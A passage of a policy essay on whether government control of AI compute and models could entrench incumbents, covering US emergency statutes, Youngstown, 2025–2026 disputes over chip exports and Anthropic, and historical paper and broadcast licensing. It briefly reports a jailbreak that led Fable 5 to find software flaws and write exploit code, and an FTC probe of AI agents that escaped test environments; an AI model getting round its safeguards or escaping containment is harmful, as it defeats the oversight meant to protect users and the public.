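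These orders already apply to data centres. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department authorised the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites. The law doesn't obviously let the secretary cut off one named customer for political reasons. But in a severe shortage, the secretary could influence who loses power first, so that an opponent's data centre is cut off early, and cite the needs of hospitals as the reason.

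A president who wants to power an ally's cluster may need help from a governor of the other party. Sofi points out that states largely oversee retail electricity rates and local distribution, while federal regulators govern the wholesale market. Less than three months after Trump's two energy determinations, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres.

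The Communications Act of 1934 contains a stronger power for wartime. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, the president can order the government to close or take control of any facility for "wire communication". The act requires no prior approval from Congress or a judge. Owners are entitled to compensation. If they reject the president's figure, they receive 75 percent of it and can sue for more.

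A data centre might count as such a facility, because the act's definition includes equipment and services "incidental" to sending signals by wire. This reading seems plausible for a cluster that answers questions from users over the internet, but strained for one that trains a model on data stored on site. A judge might read the provision narrowly because Congress wrote it for telephone and telegraph companies, but few judges would want to contradict a president in the first days of a war.

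### The steel mills and Jackson's three categories

None of these statutes plainly allows a president to take over a private cluster permanently. A president might try anyway, as Harry Truman did with the steel industry during the Korean War. On April 8, 1952, hours before a strike, Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, on the grounds that the army needed the steel. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was unlawful. Truman then returned the mills.

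Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that Truman's order had neither behind it. Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress:

1. When Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
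2. When Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on circumstances.
3. When the action goes against Congress's express or implied wishes, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. Congress had passed laws on seizing property, and Truman hadn't followed them. Congress had also considered giving presidents the power to seize property when it wrote its main law on strikes in 1947, but decided not to.

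Imagine that a president now orders the commerce secretary to take the Pennsylvania company's 100,000 chips and let a friendly firm run them, citing national security. The existing statutes would help only in part:

| Power | Stop the company using its chips | Make it work for the government | Give its chips to an ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Only through its foreign staff, customers or sites | No | No |
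| Emergency economic powers | Yes, if a foreigner has an interest in the property | Doubtful | No |
| Defense Production Act | Only by crowding out other customers | Yes | Disputed |
| Emergency electricity orders | Possibly, during a shortage | Only its generators | No |
| Communications Act | Possibly, under war or threat of war | Possibly | No, only to a government department |

The order would probably fail. The Defense Production Act originally let presidents requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. Congress also limited confiscation under IEEPA to the property of foreigners involved in hostilities. A court could reasonably conclude that Congress doesn't want presidents seizing domestic property on their own authority, which would put the order in the same position as Truman's. One seizure law, from 1948, is still in force. It lets the president take over a plant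 that refuses to fill an order for goods Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, but a law about plants and mines doesn't clearly cover a cluster that rents out computing time.

The government's lawyers would have a stronger case if they called the order an "allocation" of facilities under the Defense Production Act, because they could then claim that Congress had authorised it. The word is broad enough to make that claim plausible, but a judge would still want to know why national defence required this particular firm to have the chips.

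A more careful president could have the Pentagon place a priority order for most of the company's chips and have Commerce send a letter about its foreign users, without seizing anything. Both actions would rest on statutes, so Jackson's test would favour the president. That test depends on whether Congress authorised an action, and a president can use authorised powers for a bad reason. The company could argue separately that officials were punishing it for its speech or its customers' speech, which the First Amendment forbids. To win, it would need evidence of motive, and officials don't usually state an electoral motive in letters about national security.

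Existing law already lets a president find out who owns many of the chips, displace a company's customers, and make its foreign business difficult. It doesn't let the president forbid an American company to run a domestic cluster for domestic customers. A registry would therefore add much less to presidential power than a cluster licence would. Supporters of a licence can't fairly say that presidents already have this power, though they can say that presidents have several worse-designed substitutes. Remote enforcement would add even more than a licence, because the steel companies had time to go to court and a company whose chips were shut off remotely might not.

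### When the government commands the legislature

Britain's recent steel crisis is a useful comparison. In April 2025 ministers feared that the Chinese owner of the Scunthorpe steelworks would let the blast furnaces go out. The government recalled Parliament on a Saturday, and both houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. Ministers can now direct how a steel company uses its assets and, if the company disobeys, enter the site by force and do the work themselves.

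Truman lost because Congress hadn't given him the power he used. A prime minister with a secure majority can usually get such a power from Parliament, and British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, though it didn't delay this one.

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers requisition or confiscate property without a new act, with or without compensation. They can do this through temporary regulations if an emergency threatens serious damage and the need is urgent. The regulations lapse within seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Judges can quash the regulations, which they can't do to an act of Parliament.

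A British government that wanted a rival's data centre could therefore try to pass a law in a single day, much like the one for the Scunthorpe steelworks. The steelworks was a sympathetic case, with thousands of jobs at risk and little organised resistance. Taking a cluster from a company that worked for the opposition would be much harder to defend, and the government's own backbenchers would have to vote for it.

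## How American officials used these powers in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration used existing laws to control AI without waiting for Congress to pass new ones. Between May 2025 and October 2026, officials charged for permission to sell chips to China and decided how many chips two Gulf companies could buy. They also tried to cut a leading AI developer off from the government and its suppliers, and forced it to withdraw two models for more than two weeks. These cases are probably the best evidence so far of how an executive uses its discretion over AI. Only the chip cases directly involved compute, and both concerned exports.

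### A price for export licences

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, officials assured the company that it would get its licences. Under terms that became public in August, Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and that Huang had bargained him down.

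The administration argued that the H20 was an old chip, and that Chinese developers who relied on American hardware would be slower to switch to Huawei's. This argument supports granting the licences, but not charging for them. Critics in both parties replied that if the chip was dangerous in Chinese hands, a payment didn't make it safer. The arrangement also drew legal objections, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control law forbids fees for licence applications. Later that August, Nvidia told investors that the government still hadn't published a regulation setting out the arrangement.

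The next version had a stronger legal basis. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. In January 2026 he imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted those used in American data centres. H200s come from Taiwan, and under the new export rules they must be tested in the United States before they go to China. The government can therefore collect its share as an import duty, under a 1962 trade law and a published proclamation.

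No court has ruled on either arrangement, perhaps because the companies best placed to sue wanted to keep selling. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress block such sales, as it can with arms sales, but committee approval doesn't make the bill law.

The case is weak evidence of entrenchment because the money was meant for the Treasury and no American rival of the president lost any chips. But it shows officials setting a price for a national security permission and haggling over it with a company's chief executive, and a later president could ask for something other than money.

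### Chips for the Gulf

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited most countries to importing the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, not counting exceptions. The administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. That week, Trump visited the United Arab Emirates and announced a giant data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. News outlets reported a preliminary agreement to let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips every year, about a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42.

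The approvals that followed were slower and smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The approvals rested on ordinary export-control law. Commerce announced them but did not disclose the full terms of the licences.

Officials argued that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from China, and that the deals would bring Gulf investment to the United States. G42 had done business with China, and critics worried that chips or computing time would end up there. Both arguments are serious. The Biden administration had also approved some chip exports to the Emirates, so the policy wasn't an obvious favour.

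The president's family, however, had done business with the same people. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser, chairs both G42 and an investment firm called MGX. In September 2025 the New York Times reported that MGX had invested in a cryptocurrency exchange using $2 billion of a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, which the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, had founded. The investment had become public about two weeks before the chip agreement. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed days before Trump's January 2025 inauguration to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million.

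The White House replied that Trump's children manage his assets through a trust and that there was no conflict of interest. World Liberty denied any connection with chips, and Trump said he hadn't known about the stake. The New York Times said it had no evidence that one deal was explicitly offered in return for the other.

The reports establish the payments and their timing, but not that the payments were made in exchange for access to chips. Without published criteria for who gets chips, outsiders can't easily tell a strategic decision from a favour. Democratic senators asked for investigations, but Republicans controlled both chambers and decided what their committees investigated. Even if the payments did buy access to chips, that would be corruption rather than entrenchment, unless the money or the chips then helped the president stay in power.

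### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed the terms on which the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

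In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the new wording by 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

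Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the handover. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

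Agencies with no military role complied quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the nuclear regulator soon followed. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about what would happen if they stayed customers.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the Pentagon's reasons afterwards in a four-page memo dated March 2. One of the laws the Pentagon relied on requires the defence secretary to find in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record about what other measures the Pentagon had considered. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

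Anthropic gets much of its compute from Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, Hegseth's announcement would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic. The formal letter that followed covered only products and services for national security systems. Nobody took any chips from Anthropic, but an official with no legal power over domestic clusters had briefly threatened to cut a leading developer off from most of its compute by pressuring its suppliers.

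### What the courts made of it

The government's case was stronger than its announcements suggested. Michael feared that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour, or disable it, during a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for exceptions to its rules. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* puts the principle well: a supplier embedded in military systems shouldn't have "a private veto over lawful operations".

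Anthropic replied that it couldn't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government didn't rebut this evidence in Lin's court. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth could have accepted, and Lin agreed that he was free to choose a different AI company.

Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts. On March 26, Lin blocked the president's order, the ban on contractors and one of the designations, 27 days after the announcements. In her final ruling on August 27, she found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She relied heavily on the officials' statements about Anthropic's "arrogance" and its dealings with the press.

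The other designation rested on a 2018 procurement law and stayed in force throughout. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing military procurement during an active conflict. On September 25 it upheld the designation two to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, even with good intentions. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

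Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being treated as a security threat. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

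The two courts agreed that the laws differ but disagreed about the officials' motive. Although Trump and Hegseth had expressed their anger publicly, only one court was persuaded that they were retaliating. This is discouraging for any company that hopes to prove political retaliation over a licence.

The cost to Anthropic was also large before either court had finished. The company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller supplier, less able to pay lawyers and wait, might have accepted the Pentagon's wording by the deadline.

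### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The next confrontation took hours. On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Both products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received an export-control order to stop all foreigners, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

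The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found for Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported the officials' view that the jailbreak gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model. One senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", saying the company hadn't taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough.

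Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. It describes the jailbreak as a prompt that made the model find some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 achieved little, because other models offered the same help. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but the government could have answered by publishing its own evidence.

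The two sides also disagree about what happened on the Friday. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials first called to request that Fable 5 be taken down within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Michael later said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. The accounts are partly compatible, since Anthropic may well have been willing to repair Fable 5 but not to withdraw it before seeing the evidence.

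The government relaxed the order in stages, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on June 26 and lifting the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the conditions. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company failed to keep its commitments or if "circumstances change", a condition vague enough to cover almost any reason.

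Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The order applied only to models, and Anthropic could use the same chips for its other products, but the government ended the dispute with a claim on some of the company's compute. Testing is a sensible use for that compute, and Anthropic describes the commitment as its own proposal. But the same announcement said that its best model was coming back, so it's hard to know how freely Anthropic made the offer.

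No court examined the order, because Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. Congress didn't intervene during those 18 days either. The politics behind the reversal are still unclear. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous reports that officials feared a Chinese-linked group would gain access to Mythos, and says that some outlets credited industry criticism for the reversal.

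The order can be defended as a cautious response to a real risk. If officials believed that hackers could use Fable 5 to attack hospitals or power grids, waiting a week for a hearing would have been hard to justify. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that the government should do so through a clear and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. An emergency might justify acting before a hearing, but it doesn't explain why officials published so little in the following months.

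### Choosing who gets new models

Ten days before the Fable 5 order, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a voluntary process with three main steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking abilities.
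2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The order expressly says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. One concern about an earlier draft was that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for that draft hours before it was due to start, after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The version Trump signed twelve days later gave the government access for less than the 90 days originally planned.

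Some experts thought the order would change very little. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that most big developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. But Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* says the order sets no criteria for trusted partners and no limit on how long their privileged access can last. A developer and the government could restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. The order also doesn't define "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

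The sceptics' prediction looked weaker within a month. On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

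CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of organisations that could use their restricted cybersecurity models (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House insisted that participation was voluntary. Officials reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that it was still secret. By then the Commerce Department had also reviewed a top Google model, according to unnamed sources cited by Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

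Critics on both the left and the right call this licensing in all but name. The liberal Center for American Progress and the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both argue that a supposedly voluntary scheme has become involuntary. Even the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), which welcomes the order, warns that it could give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

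They seem right about the effect. A company can legally refuse, but after what happened to Fable 5 it knows that officials might respond with an export order the same afternoon. The system's legal basis is therefore the companies' consent and the threat of other laws, which makes it hard to challenge in court.

This system comes closer to creating exclusive access than the chip deals do. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly approving the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that this happened. The known purpose of early access is cyber defence, and the order calls for confidentiality and limits on how the government uses the models. But with no published list of partners or selection criteria, a party that suspected it had been excluded couldn't easily check.

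The government's 30-day head start on a new model might also matter in the last month of a close campaign, even if the opposition would hardly notice it in an ordinary year. The executive order doesn't explicitly prohibit campaign use, though other federal laws restrict the use of government resources for campaigning.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. They are the intelligence director Jay Clayton, the Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, the personnel director Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has no statutory authority or budget of its own.

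It therefore can't give companies orders, but its members can use their agencies' powers. Ferguson was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Michael, whose memo had justified blacklisting Anthropic, became responsible for the government's relationship with AI companies.

Kupor defended this flexible arrangement in an interview with Curi, arguing that AI changes so quickly that rigid legislation could be out of date almost at once and have unintended consequences. The trouble with fixed compute thresholds supports his point. But Congress could set the procedure in law and leave the technical standard flexible. For example, a law requiring officials to give written reasons within a week wouldn't go out of date when a new model came out.

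Later that month, interviewers from The Information asked Michael whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael said they were. Michael cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another tool. The Information's headline, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, presents his answer as a vow.

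Read charitably, Michael meant cooperation on genuine security problems, such as a jailbreak. If so, export controls are a clumsy but defensible substitute for a law that doesn't exist. But "cooperate with the government" is much broader than "protect the country from foreign hackers", which is what Congress wrote export law to do. A future company could cite Michael's remark to argue that an order was a pretext, but the remark could just as easily deter the company from provoking an order.

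Curi describes a split in the administration over this approach. Some officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, favour some oversight, while others, including Michael himself, are wary of slowing AI down. That division probably makes it harder to use these powers for a consistent political purpose. It also makes it harder for a company to predict what will get it into trouble.

### How discretion worked in practice

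| Case | Legal basis | Reasons published | Court or Congress | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China chip revenue | Unclear for the 15 percent; trade law for the 25 percent | Only for the later version | No court ruling; a House committee backed a bill | Yes, abroad |
| Gulf chip approvals | Export-control law | In general terms | Democratic senators sought investigations | Yes, abroad |
| Anthropic designations | Two procurement laws | Social media posts, then a short memo | One struck down, one upheld | Indirectly, through suppliers |
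| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control law | Very few | Neither intervened | Only models |
| Access to new models | Companies' consent | Framework still secret | Senators sent a letter | Only models |

Courts reviewed only one of the five cases, the one in which the company sued. In the other four, the companies either wanted something from the government or preferred to negotiate. This makes it less certain that judges will restrain an executive who abuses a compute licence, because they can't act until somebody brings a case. A law could help by letting customers or competitors challenge a decision, or by requiring a judge to review every emergency order.

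Congress did even less, passing no law to reverse or limit any of these actions. The president's party controlled both chambers, so this fits Levinson and Pildes's view that restraint comes mostly from the rival party. It isn't strong evidence for that view, though, since Congress is slow to act on most things and the Fable 5 controls lasted less than three weeks.

There is much less evidence that officials used these powers to keep Trump or his party in office. None of the known cases involved cutting off an opposition campaign, a newspaper or an election authority. The closest is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which one court found that officials had punished the company for criticising them. But the criticism was about weapons and surveillance, and Anthropic would have kept its contracts if it had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. Officials seem to have wanted obedience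 on a particular issue more than help winning elections.

That should lower a reader's estimate of how likely entrenchment through compute is, but only slightly. The most worrying kinds of favouritism would be hard to see under a secret framework, and the system for choosing who gets new models was only a few months old. An executive also doesn't need to start with an electoral plan, because companies that have learned to comply on security matters may be easier to pressure later about something else.

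In both disputes, Anthropic kept its data centres running and continued to sell its other models, and that income made it easier to hold out against the Pentagon for months. If its clusters had depended on a licence that officials could revoke in the national interest, Anthropic would have found it much harder to defy Hegseth's deadline.

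## Evidence from governments that controlled paper, airwaves and other scarce inputs

American officials have used these powers on AI companies for less than two years, too short a time to show whether control over AI keeps anyone in office. Governments have controlled other scarce inputs for much longer. They have registered typewriters, rationed newsprint, licensed television channels and owned all the plutonium in the country. If controlling a scarce input helps rulers stay in power, as critics of compute control fear, these cases should show some sign of it.

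The best-known cases are a biased sample, because people mostly remember the abuses. Britain rationed newsprint from 1940 into the 1950s, but few people remember this as a threat to democracy, and the governments in charge of the ration still lost the elections of 1945 and 1951.

### Romania's typewriter registry

In March 1983 Romania's communist government under Nicolae Ceaușescu decreed that typewriter owners needed police permission. Owners had to hand in a sample of their machine's type every year and after any repair, so that the police could match an anonymous leaflet to the typewriter that produced it. The police could refuse anyone they considered a danger to public order. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983) covered the restrictions three weeks after the decree.

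The decree is probably the closest historical parallel to a chip registry, but it went further by requiring a permit from the start and by collecting type samples, which helped the police find out who had written what. A record that a company has 100,000 chips in Pennsylvania contains nothing about its customers' work. A closer modern equivalent would be a rule requiring every AI model to mark its answers so that officials can trace them to a user.

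Ceaușescu had already ruled for eighteen years by 1983, with a large secret police and no legal opposition, so the decree can't be what entrenched him. It also didn't keep him in power. In December 1989 protests spread from Timișoara to Bucharest in less than a week, largely by word of mouth and foreign radio, and the new government repealed the decree within days of his fall. The decree may well have deterred people from typing leaflets. But police who can arrest anyone have little need for a registry, so Romania is poor evidence about what a registry would do in a country with independent courts and rival parties.

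### Newsprint in Mexico

Mexico's government set up a state company, PIPSA, in 1935, after years of complaints about high prices and poor distribution under a private paper monopoly. For the next 55 years, no other company could make or import newsprint. In the Los Angeles Times' *Mexico Allows Newspapers to Import Own Newsprint*, Alejandro Junco, publisher of the combative Monterrey daily *El Norte*, says that in August 1974 his newspaper received only 17 percent of the newsprint it had received the month before, while its competitors could have as much as they wanted.

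An official who allocates paper this way doesn't have to ban an article or even mention one. Yet *El Norte* survived, and Junco was still its publisher when President Carlos Salinas opened the border to imported newsprint in April 1990. The Inter American Press Association's *Mexico* (1990) welcomed the change and compared PIPSA's monopoly to the sword of Damocles.

Some Mexicans thought outsiders exaggerated the threat of losing newsprint. Nieman Reports' *The Kept Mexican Press* (1992) flatly denies that the government controlled newspapers through newsprint, and says it used advertising instead. Officials would threaten to withdraw government advertisements from a newspaper that refused to print a story or, more often, to suppress one. The two views are compatible if PIPSA, the state newsprint monopoly, rarely had to cut a newspaper's supply. But if the government could get the same result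 with advertising, it didn't need a paper monopoly.

It is also hard to credit PIPSA with keeping anyone in power, because the Institutional Revolutionary Party, under its various names, held the presidency from 1929 to 2000, including six years before PIPSA existed and ten years after it lost its monopoly. Control of newsprint may have made it easier for the party to govern, but the party also used unions, patronage and, at times, election fraud.

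When Salinas offered to sell PIPSA in 1989, publishers objected that a private monopoly would be worse. They preferred a choice of suppliers and got it, but the government could still skew the market. In 1996 it raised the duty on imported newsprint from 6 to 15 percent, and IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, relayed a complaint that this protected PIPSA.

### India's page limits

India's government also rationed newsprint, but newspapers there could take it to court. In 1961 they had already defeated a law that tied the number of pages a newspaper could print to its price, in the Supreme Court of India's *Sakal Papers (P) Ltd., and Others vs. The Union of India* (1961). The government then used its import rules to impose new limits. Under the newsprint policy for 1972–73:

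- no daily could get paper for more than ten pages;
- a large newspaper couldn't print fewer copies in order to print more pages;
- a company that owned several newspapers couldn't use its own quota to start another newspaper or a new edition.

India's government said its newsprint rules shared out a scarce import fairly and helped small newspapers catch up with big ones. The publisher of the *Times of India* and others sued. In *Bennett Coleman & Co. & Ors. vs. Union of India & Ors* (1972), a majority of the Supreme Court of India struck down the page limit and most of the related rules, calling them "newspaper control" in the guise of newsprint control. Justice Beg agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the law let officials decide how much paper a newspaper needed, but not how the newspaper used it afterwards.

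Justice Mathew's dissent is still a good defence of rationing. He argued that when there isn't enough paper to go round, some newspapers have to shrink, and that a fair ration that shrinks them doesn't take away anyone's freedom of speech. He also thought it acceptable to favour newspapers that earlier policies had disadvantaged. A government that reserved scarce chips for universities could make much the same argument.

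The ruling left officials in control of the import and distribution of newsprint, and the judges said courts shouldn't second-guess such decisions unless someone alleged bad faith. *El Norte*'s complaint was about quantity, so the Indian ruling would have helped it only if Junco could show that officials had cut its supply out of malice. The equivalent rule for compute would stop officials from telling a company which models to run on its chips, but not from giving it very few chips.

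The government also controlled the supply of electricity to the presses. When Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975, officials cut the power to most of Delhi's newspaper presses on the first night, and then imposed censorship. She governed without effective opposition for 21 months. In January 1977 she called an election for March, apparently expecting to win, and lost her own seat.

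### Nixon and the *Washington Post*'s licences

An American television station needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In the 1970s, anyone could apply to take over a licence when it came up for renewal. The licences of the *Washington Post* company's two Florida stations came up in early 1973, just after Richard Nixon's re-election and while the newspaper was investigating the Watergate scandal.

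Nixon had been thinking about this for months. A tape log published by the Richard Nixon Foundation records a memo he dictated in August 1972, which touched on television licences, plans for after the election and the *Post*'s owner, Katharine Graham. He later predicted that the *Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" getting its stations renewed. On September 15, he told his aides, "We have not used the power in this first four years", and promised that things would change, according to the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting*.

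*A Rememberance of Courage* (D'Alemberte, 2002) is an account by a lawyer who defended the *Post*'s two Florida television stations. Florida had about thirty stations, and rivals applied for the licences of only those two. If the challengers had picked two stations at random, the odds against choosing that pair would have been 434 to 1. The applicants were new companies with no broadcasting experience but extensive experience in Republican politics. *Post-Newsweek first victim in 1973 challenge season* (Broadcasting, 1973), a trade magazine report from that January, also noted that Nixon's supporters were prominent among them. But the same report counted 143 stations with unresolved renewals, and challenges were common enough that a political one could pass as routine.

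The *Post*'s share price fell from $38 to $16 or $17 in the months that followed, according to D'Alemberte. The whole stock market was also falling, so the challenges can't explain the entire drop, but they clearly contributed. The company kept broadcasting under its licences throughout, so most of the damage came from the possibility of losing them.

The FCC eventually renewed both licences. D'Alemberte credits this to the integrity of its chairman, Dean Burch, a former chairman of the Republican Party, and to Graham's refusal to compromise. The *Post* kept reporting on Watergate, and Nixon resigned in August 1974. The licensing system gave Nixon's allies a way to punish a newspaper, but the decision belonged to commissioners who refused to follow instructions.

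### Venezuela's refusal to renew RCTV

In December 2006, President Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela announced that it wouldn't renew the broadcast licence of RCTV, the country's oldest and most-watched television channel, whose news was fiercely hostile to him. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in April 2007. When the 20-year licence expired at midnight on May 27, RCTV went off the air, and a new state channel, TVES, took over its channel number and transmitters.

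The government had a case against RCTV, which had backed a failed coup against Chávez in April 2002 and an oil strike meant to topple him later that year. Common Dreams' *Venezuela and Media Fact and Fiction* (2007) adds that licences everywhere have terms, that the opposition still dominated the private media, and that RCTV's owners could move to cable. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Static in Venezuela* replies that the process was arbitrary and opaque. RCTV said regulators had warned but never penalised it, and had left alone other stations that they had penalised. RCTV moved to cable in the summer of 2007, but the government shut it down there too in 2010.

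The effect on other broadcasters was probably more useful to Chávez than silencing RCTV. Dozens of television and radio stations were also waiting for renewals, and the committee found that some had toned down their criticism. Two of the four big private channels had already softened theirs in 2004, the first after its owner met Chávez. Human Rights Watch reported in 2008 that Venezuela still had a vibrant public debate, but that the government had given its critics strong reasons to censor themselves. This is good evidence that punishing one company publicly can make a whole industry cautious.

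International judges sided with RCTV far too late. Bertoni's *Finally, Something New Under the Sun!* describes a 2015 ruling in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Venezuela had violated freedom of expression and ordered it to return RCTV's seized equipment. Chávez had been dead for two years by then, and Venezuela's Supreme Court declared the ruling unenforceable.

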